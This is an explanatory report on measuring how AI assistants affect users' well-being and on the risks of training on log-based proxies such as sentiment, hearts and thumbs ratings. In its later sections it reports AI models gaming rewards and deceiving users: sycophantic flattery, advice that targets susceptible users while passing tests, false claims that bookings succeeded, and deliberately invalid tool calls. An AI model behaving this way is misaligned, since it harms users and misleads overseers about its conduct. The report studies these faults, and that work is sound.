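Suppose that neither voice nor text affects loneliness. A quarter of the participants score 3 on the loneliness scale and the rest score 2. With text, only those who score 3 talk for more than ten minutes a day. With voice, which is more engaging, everyone does. Among people who talk for more than ten minutes, average loneliness is then 3 with text and 2.25 with voice. Voice seems to reduce loneliness, but its average is lower only because the less lonely people also talk for more than ten minutes.

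Adjusting for loneliness at the start, as the researchers did, would remove this error but not errors from differences they didn't measure. Comparing two assistants using only conversations of the same length can lead to the same kind of error, because upset users may leave one of them sooner. A safer comparison includes everyone who started a conversation with either assistant, however soon they left.

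### Heavy use and worse outcomes

In the trial, people who used ChatGPT longer ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. But the researchers randomised only the mode and the task, and participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the required five minutes a day. Most did little more than that, and a small number did far more.

Adjusting for how people felt at the start helps only partly. A participant whose partner leaves in the second week might talk to ChatGPT every night and be lonelier at the end of the month. The break-up could explain both, but her answers from the start of the study wouldn't reflect it. Heavy use may also have harmed some people. According to the joint summary by OpenAI and MIT Media Lab, the study's design cannot establish whether longer use or seeing the chatbot as a friend caused the worse outcomes.

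The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, as the researchers acknowledge, so it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the fall in loneliness or the fall in socialising. Both might have happened anyway, for example because of the time of year or because filling in the same questionnaire repeatedly changes people's answers.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included a control group. For three weeks, some participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes a day, while others played word games. The study found no significant difference in loneliness, social health or effects on relationships. This makes a large average effect on these outcomes in either direction less likely over a few weeks, at least compared with word games. The chatbot group did report more desire to connect with other people after one week (1.95 against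 1.46) and after two (1.94 against 1.49).

Dropout could also have biased the OpenAI and MIT trial, which only 39% of recruits finished. If lonely people found the neutral voice tiresome and quit, for instance, those who remained in that group would look less lonely even if the voice had no effect on loneliness. Small groups also make rare harms nearly impossible to detect. If a mode seriously harmed one person in 100, a condition with 109 people would contain about one such case.

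### Randomising how the assistant behaves

A company can randomly vary its assistant's behaviour, then compare the log labels and users' self-reports between versions. Users of each version will, on average, have the same tendency to recover from a bad mood and the same habits of politeness, so these effects cancel out.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of Llama 3.1 70B, which ranged from cold and formal to very warm. Participants had a short conversation with the model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers made the versions with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. Here the trait was relationship-seeking, which included humour, claims of feelings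 and signs of personal interest in the user.

Over the month, people rated the warm versions an average of 7.4 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. The advantage shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The warm versions also made people about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, which comparing only the two extremes would have missed. But four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve people's psychosocial health.

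Kirk and colleagues ran a second trial to see what repeated use added. In it, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered questions a month later. Both samples came from the same pool, but comparing the trials is sound only if the people in them were alike.

Random assignment supports a causal conclusion only if people don't drop out of one version more than another for reasons related to how they feel. In Kirk and colleagues' trials, 89% and 87% of participants finished. The classifier must also be equally accurate on every version's conversations, and its labels must describe the user. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the engaging voice led to more labels on the assistant's messages than the neutral voice did, but not on the users' messages. A company that combined the two sets of labels would have partly measured the effect of its own instructions on the model.

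Ethical limits on these trials are tighter than on an ordinary product test. An experimenter can't knowingly give distressed people an assistant expected to harm them, so trials provide the least evidence about the cases that cause most concern. Kirk and colleagues had ethics approval and informed consent, and monitored participants throughout. Luettgau and colleagues used a filter for harmful advice, so their trial tested a safer assistant than ordinary GPT-4o. Asking for consent also changes who takes part, and perhaps how they talk.

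### Staggered releases

Companies often release a new version to some users before others. If they choose the order at random, those still waiting show what would have happened without the release:

effect = change among early users − change among waiting users

Suppose average mood in a weekly survey rises from 6.0 to 6.4 among people who get a new version in March, and from 6.0 to 6.3 among those who wait until May. The estimated effect of the new version is the difference between the two increases, 0.1 points. The other 0.3 points may be due to spring, since mood rose by that much in the group still waiting.

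If a new version isn't released to users in random order, comparing those who have it with those who don't yet have it works only if both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful if paying customers get the new version first, or if people can switch versions. The ALEKS study of maths practice relied on similar reasoning when it used graphing problems as a comparison for word problems.

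Users lose little by waiting a few weeks when the company has to release gradually anyway. But choosing who gets access first in order to study people's emotions makes the release an experiment, and OpenAI's own researchers believe users should opt in to such experiments.

### Encouraging people to use it

Researchers usually can't force people to confide in an assistant or forbid them to, but they can randomly encourage some people to do it. They can then compare everyone who was encouraged with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they used the assistant. Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in use gives the effect on people who used the assistant because of the encouragement.

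For example, a company sends half of a group of volunteers a reminder that the assistant can help them talk through a problem. In the following month, 30% of those who got the reminder do so, compared with 20% of the others, and their average moods are 6.05 and 6.00. The estimated effect is

(6.05 − 6.00) / (0.30 − 0.20) = 0.5 points

This estimate assumes that the reminder affects mood only by changing whether people use the assistant, and that it discourages nobody from using it. If the reminder also prompts someone to call a friend, the estimate will attribute the call's effect on mood to the assistant. The estimate doesn't cover people who would have confided in the assistant without a reminder, who may include the most dependent users. If the reminder persuades few people to use the assistant, the study must be large. With a standard deviation in mood of 2 points, researchers would need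 about 25,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 0.05-point difference in average mood between the groups.

The logic-puzzle experiment that varied the price of AI help and OpenAI's trial of study mode used similar designs. Tappin suggests the opposite approach, borrowed from social media research, in which people agree to stop using a service for a while. That would come closer to measuring what an assistant replaces. But it would be hard to justify asking people to give up an assistant they rely on in a crisis, and equally hard to justify nudging lonely people towards one.

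### Following people up

Asking people later how they are doing provides the outcomes that logs lack, but doesn't show how they would have fared without the assistant. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and linked sustained use for companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Measuring use before the outcome makes it less likely that the outcome caused the use, but something else, such as a move to a new city, could still have led to both companionship use and lower well-being. A key question also changed between rounds. Respondents first chose their main reason for using chatbots, and later rated each reason separately. 404 Media describes a longer study that surveyed more than 2,000 people every three months for a year and linked higher reported chatbot use to more loneliness, but there too something else could have caused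 both.

A follow-up is much more informative when researchers have randomly assigned people beforehand. In the UK trial of personal advice, about 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Between 6% and 8% in each condition had developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above a clinical threshold, or had got meaningfully worse. The rates were much the same among people who had chatted about hobbies, so discussing a problem with GPT-4o probably wasn't the reason for most of these cases. A company that had followed up only people who asked for advice might have blamed its assistant. Participants whose GPT-4o had their personal details followed its advice slightly more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported slightly higher well-being at follow-up, though no higher than the hobby group.

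A company that wants to link a follow-up to a log has to keep an identifier that connects someone's most private conversations to their later answers. It needs permission for this, and the people who agree and then reply may be those for whom things went well. Anthropic has proposed interviewing people after they receive guidance from Claude. Karin could then say whether she sent the message and how Paul took it. She could also say what she thinks she would have done without Claude, but that would be a guess.

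## Comparing model versions with log measures

A company can label conversations from before and after a release and compare the averages without running a trial. But unless it assigns versions to users at random, the users, their tasks, the classifier and the definitions may all have changed along with the model.

### When the mix of conversations changes

Suppose a classifier labels task success for two versions of an assistant.

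| | Old model: share of conversations | Old model: success | New model: share of conversations | New model: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90% | 80% | 70% | 82% |
| Personal | 10% | 60% | 30% | 62% |
| Overall | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |

The new model succeeds more often in both kinds of conversation, but the overall success rate falls because personal conversations, which succeed less often with either model, have become three times as common. To separate the two effects, an analyst can apply the old success rates to the new mix, which gives 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%. The change in mix lowered the overall success rate by 4 points, and the new model raised it by 2.

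This correction accounts only for differences that the company has labelled. If developers trust the new model with harder programs, its 82% understates the improvement, and labelling those conversations only as "coding" won't correct for this. When a model improves at one thing and gets worse at another, the corrected result also depends on which mix of conversations is used. A model that gained 4 points on coding and lost 6 on personal conversations would be 3 points better overall in the old mix, 1 point better in the new one, and 1 point worse if the two kinds were equally common.

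A new classifier or definition can also shift the score, so a company that changes either has to relabel the old conversations, which it can do only if it kept them.

Rates can also drift while the model stays the same. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour through several releases of GPT-5 models. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while a single model was in service than it changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may come from OpenAI adjusting the model's instructions between releases. An analyst who compares the weeks just before and after a release could easily mistake such drift for an effect of the new model.

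### Three measures of one update

On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. It published three kinds of evidence about the change.

| | Live traffic: undesired responses | Automated tests: acceptable responses | Clinicians' ratings: undesired responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% fewer | 27% before, 92% after | 39% fewer (677 rated) |
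| Suicide and self-harm | 65% fewer | 77% before, 91% after | 52% fewer (630 rated) |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% fewer | 50% before, 97% after | 42% fewer (507 rated) |
| Compared with | GPT-5, August version | GPT-5, August version | GPT-4o |

In the automated tests, unacceptable responses fell by about 90% for psychosis and mania, 61% for self-harm and 95% for emotional reliance.

The choice of test conversations probably explains much of this. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August model was bound to score low. The company says the error rates do not represent average traffic. Improvements were smaller on two other tests, of self-harm intent and self-harm instructions, where unacceptable responses fell by 47% and 44%.

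The estimates from live traffic are closer to what users experienced, but they reflect the whole service rather than the model alone. OpenAI had also begun sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and it credits the fall in bad responses about self-harm to added safeguards as well as the new model. It published only the relative change, so a 65% reduction could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

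OpenAI's clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an older model that may have been better or worse than the August version of GPT-5. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, and random disagreement makes an improvement look smaller. Suppose undesired responses really fell from 40% to 10%, a reduction of 75%, but each clinician misjudges 15% of responses at random. Two clinicians would agree about 75% of the time, as OpenAI's did, and their ratings would show a fall from 43% to 22%, a reduction of only 49%.

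The clinicians' ratings are still the most independent of the three measures, because the other two are based on OpenAI's own guides to desired behaviour. All three are grades of what the assistant wrote, so none measures whether the people in distress fared better.

### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's study of personal guidance also led to a comparison of model versions. The researchers drew a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. They excluded requests for facts or for opinions in general terms. Health and wellness made up 27% of these conversations, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%.

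Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled Claude's replies for sycophancy, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. Common faults included agreeing that another person was in the wrong based only on the user's account, and helping users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were a much more common topic than spirituality and accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations. The overall rate therefore depends on what people ask about. If relationships grew from 12% to 20% of guidance conversations, the overall rate would rise from 9% to about 10.5% even if Claude's behavior didn't change.

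Anthropic found that users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and that Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback explains little of the higher sycophancy rate in relationship conversations. If six more conversations in every 100 include pushback, and each is 9 percentage points more likely to be sycophantic, the sycophancy rate rises by only about half a percentage point. Unless pushback affects Claude far more in relationship conversations than elsewhere, most of the difference must have another cause. One possible cause, which Anthropic also mentions, is that Claude gets only one side of the story.

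Anthropic used artificial relationship scenarios, based on the ways users pushed back, to train Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. It then tested the new models by giving them parts of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and having them write the next reply. Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship conversations, and the rate also fell across all guidance conversations. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure, while Opus 4.7 said that the texts were not clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

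Anthropic cautions that many things change between versions, so it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data.

### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Replaying the same conversations through every model keeps changes in the mix of conversations from affecting the comparison. But choosing conversations in which old models failed favours the new one. Suppose two models are each sycophantic in 10% of conversations, the old model always fails in the same ones, and the new model's failures are unrelated to these. In a test built from the old model's failures, the old model would fail every time and the new one only 10% of the time, even though neither is better overall. The test would also leave out most of the conversations in which the new model fails.

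Replay also makes each model look worse than it would in ordinary use, because the model reads the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them. Anthropic compares this to steering a ship that is already moving. The conversations also came only from users who had pressed the feedback button, and these users may not be typical.

Anthropic had used replay before, alongside other tests, to compare the Claude 4.5 models with Opus 4.1. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately, where Anthropic gave a figure.

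| Test | Opus 4.1 | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk of self-harm | 97.2% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Longer test conversations about suicide and self-harm | 56% | Not given | 78% | 86% |
| Replay of real conversations about mental health and self-harm | 36% | Not given | 73% | 91% |
| Replay of real conversations for sycophancy | Not given | 37% | 16.5% | 10% |

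Opus 4.5 was better than Opus 4.1 by 1.4, 30 or 55 points, depending on the test. Anthropic says that replaying the self-harm conversations measures whether a new model can recover from an older one's mistakes, not how likely the new model is to respond well from the start.

The sycophancy replay used a broad set of older conversations rather than known failures, so some may have contained little to correct. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to training that emphasised pushback, which users sometimes found excessive. Lower sycophancy can therefore come with problems that the sycophancy score doesn't measure. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

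Replay can't show how users would have responded to the new replies, because no user reads them. Suppose Karin wrote that Paul was out to get her, and the old model agreed. In a replay, the new model replies that it has heard only her side, and the classifier records an improvement. But Karin's next message in the log answers the old reply. If she had seen the new one, she might have reconsidered, argued until the model gave in, or left for a more agreeable assistant. Researchers can use replay to compare labels for the assistant's behaviour, but not users' sentiment shift or satisfaction.

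### Replaying ordinary conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the bias towards old failures by drawing conversations at random from recent ChatGPT traffic. They kept each conversation up to a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model with fixed instructions then counted misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in the model's replies to real users, so the researchers could check their forecasts.

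Replay, which uses a random sample of conversations, was compared with OpenAI's tests of challenging prompts, which are real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among categories whose live rate changed by at least half, replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. This is good evidence that a random sample of conversations predicts what will happen after a release better than a collection of past failures does.

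Predicting the size of a change was harder. The table shows the results for replies that broke OpenAI's rules on self-harm. Live and replay rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Release | Live rate | Replay rate | Failures on challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 5.6 to 5.5 | 5.8 to 6.2 | 5.1% to 7.2% |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 5.5 to 5.0 | 7.3 to 1.3 | 7.2% to 4.7% |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 5.0 to 3.7 | 6.2 to 5.5 | 4.7% to 1.3% |

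Replay before the release of GPT-5.2 suggested a fall of about 80%, but the live rate fell by only 9%. In tests before the release of GPT-5.4, failures on challenging prompts fell by 72%, while the live rate fell by 26%. Chance may explain some of these differences because the replies being counted are rare.

Across all 20 categories for GPT-5.4, replay did no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same. Its largest forecast error was a factor of 21, for a fault in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while appearing to search. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test setup and the real service. Changes in the conversations would have caused errors of no more than about 2.5-fold, which suggests that the mix of conversations changed only modestly over that release.

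The method covers only one new reply at a time. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments, but the method could miss emotional reliance, which may develop over weeks. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour found in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

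Outsiders can try a version of this method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and their predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 63.9% of the time. Their errors were typically a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic.

### System cards in the second half of 2026

When companies release a new model, they publish a system card describing its abilities and safety tests. Most of the well-being results in recent cards come from difficult test conversations rather than live traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the new model scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. The test used hard examples derived from real conversations, and OpenAI says the scores do not estimate how often problems occur in typical use.

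Anthropic also reported tests run before release. It described Claude Opus 5's results on user well-being and several other safety topics as comparable to those of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports mixed results on a similar group of topics compared with Mythos 5. The safety instructions Anthropic gives the model on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests, so a test without them may not match what users see.

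OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that is closer to live traffic. OpenAI replayed recent GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and forecast that mental health responses that break its rules would fall from 0.03% to 0.02% of replies. Comparing the two replays removes errors that affect both equally. But OpenAI used a lenient threshold for statistical significance (0.1) and did not correct for testing many categories, so chance could explain the fall. It also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed its replay method since making them.

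A month later, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT and compared it with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the results.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, fixed conversations | 93.7% | 93.4% |
| Self-harm, users under 18 | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Self-harm, simulated users | 96.7% | 90.1% |
| Emotional reliance, simulated users | 98.9% | 96.1% |

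In the test with simulated users, the model's replies can change the course of the conversation, and the score is the share of all the model's messages that follow OpenAI's rules. On this test, the share of messages about self-harm that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. The other two self-harm tests showed no significant change.

OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses in experiments with live users, and said it would investigate the disagreement. It gave no figures for those experiments, and a small experiment could have missed an increase. If about 4 in 100,000 live replies broke the self-harm rules, close to the rate for GPT-5.4, OpenAI would need about 200,000 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a threefold increase. It would need about 11 million from each to detect an increase of one-fifth.

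## When the measure becomes a training target

A company can use a measure based on conversation logs to monitor a deployed model, to choose which version to release, or to train a model to score higher. The risk of being misled by the measure's faults is lowest in monitoring, higher in choosing a version, and highest in training.

Monitoring a measure does not change the assistant. If users' tone improves only because people have become more polite, the company draws a wrong conclusion, but users get the same answers as before.

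Choosing between versions by their scores can make the measure less reliable. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and chance moves each one's average sentiment shift by about 0.01. The highest-scoring version will look about 0.015 better than it is. If the versions differ in how much they flatter people, the company may also pick the one that flatters most.

Training applies far more optimization pressure. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, a reward function scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Over thousands of rounds, a kind of reply that the original model rarely wrote can become common.

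### Why a good proxy can fail

Suppose a model gives three kinds of reply to people who describe personal problems. On an invented scale of benefit, a flattering reply does as much harm as a helpful one does good.

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Average sentiment shift | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 0 | 0 |
| Helpful | 29% | +0.3 | +1 |
| Flattering | 1% | +0.5 | −1 |

Sentiment shift is a good proxy for benefit here, with a correlation of 0.84. Suppose the company has the model draft several replies to each user and sends the kind of reply with the highest average shift.

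| Drafts per user | Flattering replies sent | Average sentiment shift | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 47% | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 92% | 0.48 | −0.85 |

At first the values in both columns rise, because most of the high-scoring drafts are helpful. With more drafts, there is nearly always a flattering one, and it gets the highest score. A company that sees only the sentiment column has no reason to stop at 16 drafts.

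*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also uses the number of drafts to represent the strength of optimisation. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's preferences. Developers usually limit how far the model can move from its starting point:

objective = average reward − β × divergence from the original model

A larger β penalizes the model more for moving away from the original. This slows the drift towards flattery, but also the improvement in helpfulness.

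### Raising sentiment shift without helping

Suppose Karin pastes in her emails with Paul. They show that he warned her about the mistake before the report went out, but she hasn't noticed. An assistant trained to raise sentiment shift could improve her score in several ways.

| What the assistant does | Effect on her score | Effect on Karin |
|---|---|---|
| Soothes her | Her last messages are calmer | The quarrel is no closer to being settled |
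| Praises how she handled it | She replies warmly | She is surer that Paul is wrong |
| Asks "Did that help?" | She answers "Yes, thanks" | None |
| Leaves out Paul's warning | She has no reason to object | She hears about it from Paul, in front of the team |
| Asks early on how bad it felt | Her second and third messages are more negative, which lowers her opening score | She goes over the humiliation again |

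Soothing can be all the help someone needs. But an assistant could raise the score either by soothing Karin or by helping her settle the quarrel, and the reward would be the same. Telling her about the warning might lower the reward.

### One signal in all three uses

Meta tried all three uses with the heart emoji people can attach to its chatbot's replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1% of replies got a heart.

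People whose share of hearts on their first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The researchers took this as a sign of longer-term satisfaction, though people may also return because they have become dependent.

Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether users would give a reply a heart. They tested it on ten versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts. The model's average score for each version's replies to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They concluded that the score could help decide which versions to release, but only alongside other checks, because it mainly captures positive tone.

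Finally, they used the score as a reward, together with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to only about 280 more per million replies. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, since it comes from a model trained on annotators' preferences, but a 16% fall is a large loss for so few extra hearts.

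People often give a heart as they leave, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The trained models therefore tended to close conversations. They asked about half as many follow-up questions, and one high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was a goodbye that wished them a wonderful day. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where approval is especially weak evidence of benefit.

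The score still predicted whether hearts rose or fell after training, but the link between hearts and help weakened. A company that checked only whether its score predicted hearts would have missed this.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), the fullest account of the problem, explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

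OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. This early assessment gave no figures for how much each change contributed, so the episode doesn't show that thumbs ratings alone caused the shift.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users.

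The user trial could not have been an independent check, because the measures OpenAI lists for such trials include thumbs ratings, which it had also added to the training reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people would score well on both the trial and the training reward.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

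In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later committed to adding sycophancy tests to its release process and to blocking releases over issues such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good.

### When only some users reward bad answers

The change in GPT-4o was widespread enough for OpenAI to notice within days. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a version of the problem that would be harder to spot in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, in settings where a harmful or dishonest answer could win approval.

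In the emotional-support setting, the researchers made only some users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful choices. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and encouraged their harmful choices, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity were no different from the original model's.

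The researchers chose what the simulated users rewarded, and the models are now old, so the experiment shows that such targeting can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. But because it can happen, a good average for tone, satisfaction or test results can hide serious harm to a few people.

### Learning from corrections

A user's next message often contains more information than a thumbs-up, because it may explain what was wrong. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, use this directly. Their method shows the model the user's follow-up and asks how likely each word of its earlier reply would have been if it had known what the user would say:

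score for a word = log (probability with the follow-up / probability without it)

If Karin answers a long draft with "make it shorter", the model assigns padding a lower probability after seeing her message. The padding words get negative scores, and training makes them rarer.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B's win rate rose from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard problems, mainly in maths and coding, fell from 9.0% to 7.8%. None of the tests measured whether users were better off.

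*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* reports larger gains. Its researchers had a model rewrite replies that users had complained about, then trained it to prefer the rewrites. A language model imitating the users preferred the trained model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 52.0% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. Ten people also compared the trained and untrained models, and favored the trained one in 72.6% of comparisons. But the gains depended on using a preference model to filter out poor examples. In one test, the improvement was 23.4 points with the filter and only 2.5 without it, so users' messages helped little without an outside standard of quality.

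Training on whether feedback is positive or negative, while ignoring its content, can make a model worse. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* tested this approach on Vicuna-7B, whose score on the harder WildBench test fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on one set of conversations and to 24.3 after training on another. Mistral-7B improved on an easier test. The researchers found that users sometimes praised a model for complying with an improper request, so training on praise would reinforce that behavior.

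Programming offers firmer evidence, such as whether people keep the code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains its coding agent on live users' reactions and releases a new version as often as every five hours. In a randomised comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%.

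Even so, the agent learned to avoid bad scores in two ways. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid tool calls, so the agent made invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar problem. Its model was trained with simulated users, some of whom withheld information until asked, and it began asking unnecessary questions in other conversations. Meta's reward for hearts instead halved the number of follow-up questions. Neither reward measured whether a question would help the person answering it.

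Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, since real users trying to get something done will object. That is plausible when the code doesn't work, but less plausible for Karin, who won't object to flattery she believes.

### The case for using logs anyway

A company that ignored its logs would have to rely on standards written by experts and applied by paid annotators or other models. Those standards also miss things that users need. Annotators usually judge isolated answers to other people's questions, and the results don't affect them.

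People also want different kinds of answers. In a sample of 5,000 WildChat users, *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* found that 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred answers a beginner could follow. Any single standard would serve one of these groups badly, and users' messages show which group they belong to.

User feedback can also identify faults that a model can't detect alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had two models revise replies that real users had criticised. Showing the models the criticism raised the share of revisions that fixed the problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

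The researchers then looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. A strong language model compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. It chose the fixed one in 34% of the larger model's cases and 54% of the smaller model's, so a company that relied on such a judge could discard real improvements.

These figures for real conversations are uncertain because another language model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human check (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much better (0.81) in a more controlled test, where the researchers inserted known errors into good answers. In that test, feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. The feedback was simulated, but the result supports the view that corrections contain useful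 information.

Leaving user feedback out of training would not prevent sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that the preference datasets used to train models reward social sycophancy. The preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested also did not reliably disfavour disempowering answers.

Logs therefore seem most useful for training when a message identifies a checkable fault, such as a wrong format or a missing fact, and least useful when the reward is general approval. Complaints need checking too, because Karin might object as strongly to a true account of Paul's warning as to a false one.

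### Protections

One protection is to keep some measures out of training and use them to check how training has affected the others. A company that trains on thumbs ratings, for instance, could judge the result by what people say in interviews a month later. But if the company uses a held-out measure to choose between dozens of versions, it is still optimizing for that measure. The measure also has to cover the conversations where the harm occurs, which the standard sycophancy tests in the 2024 experiment did not.

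Another option is to combine measures that fail in different ways. Besides the language model that scored whole transcripts, Gooding and Grefenstette tested a model given only patterns such as timing, repetition and drift from the user's goal. It predicted users' preferences about as well as the language model did (68.2% accuracy against 70.0%). Their predictions differed on 38.7% of pairs, and a combination of the two models was right 80.2% of the time.

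The researchers did not train an assistant on the combined score, so nobody knows whether it would remain accurate if they did. Some of its parts look easy to exploit. For example, users were more satisfied when the assistant took longer to reply, so a model could raise its score by responding slowly. Combining tone with thumbs ratings would offer less protection than it seems to, because flattery raises both. Meta's experiment included separate rewards for helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness still fell.

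Companies can also penalise known tricks. Beam's team added graders for unnecessary content and for withholding an answer, and weighted each penalty by how precisely its grader matched human labels. Unnecessary questions became less common. They also found that the qualities people value in a reply change over time, so graders need regular checks against new human judgements.

Filtering can push a model towards faults that the filter misses. In one experiment by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, an assistant learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. When the researchers removed conversations that another model judged harmful, the assistant stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three-quarters of the training examples, did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the emotional-support setting, though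 it improved the model's scores on safety tests.

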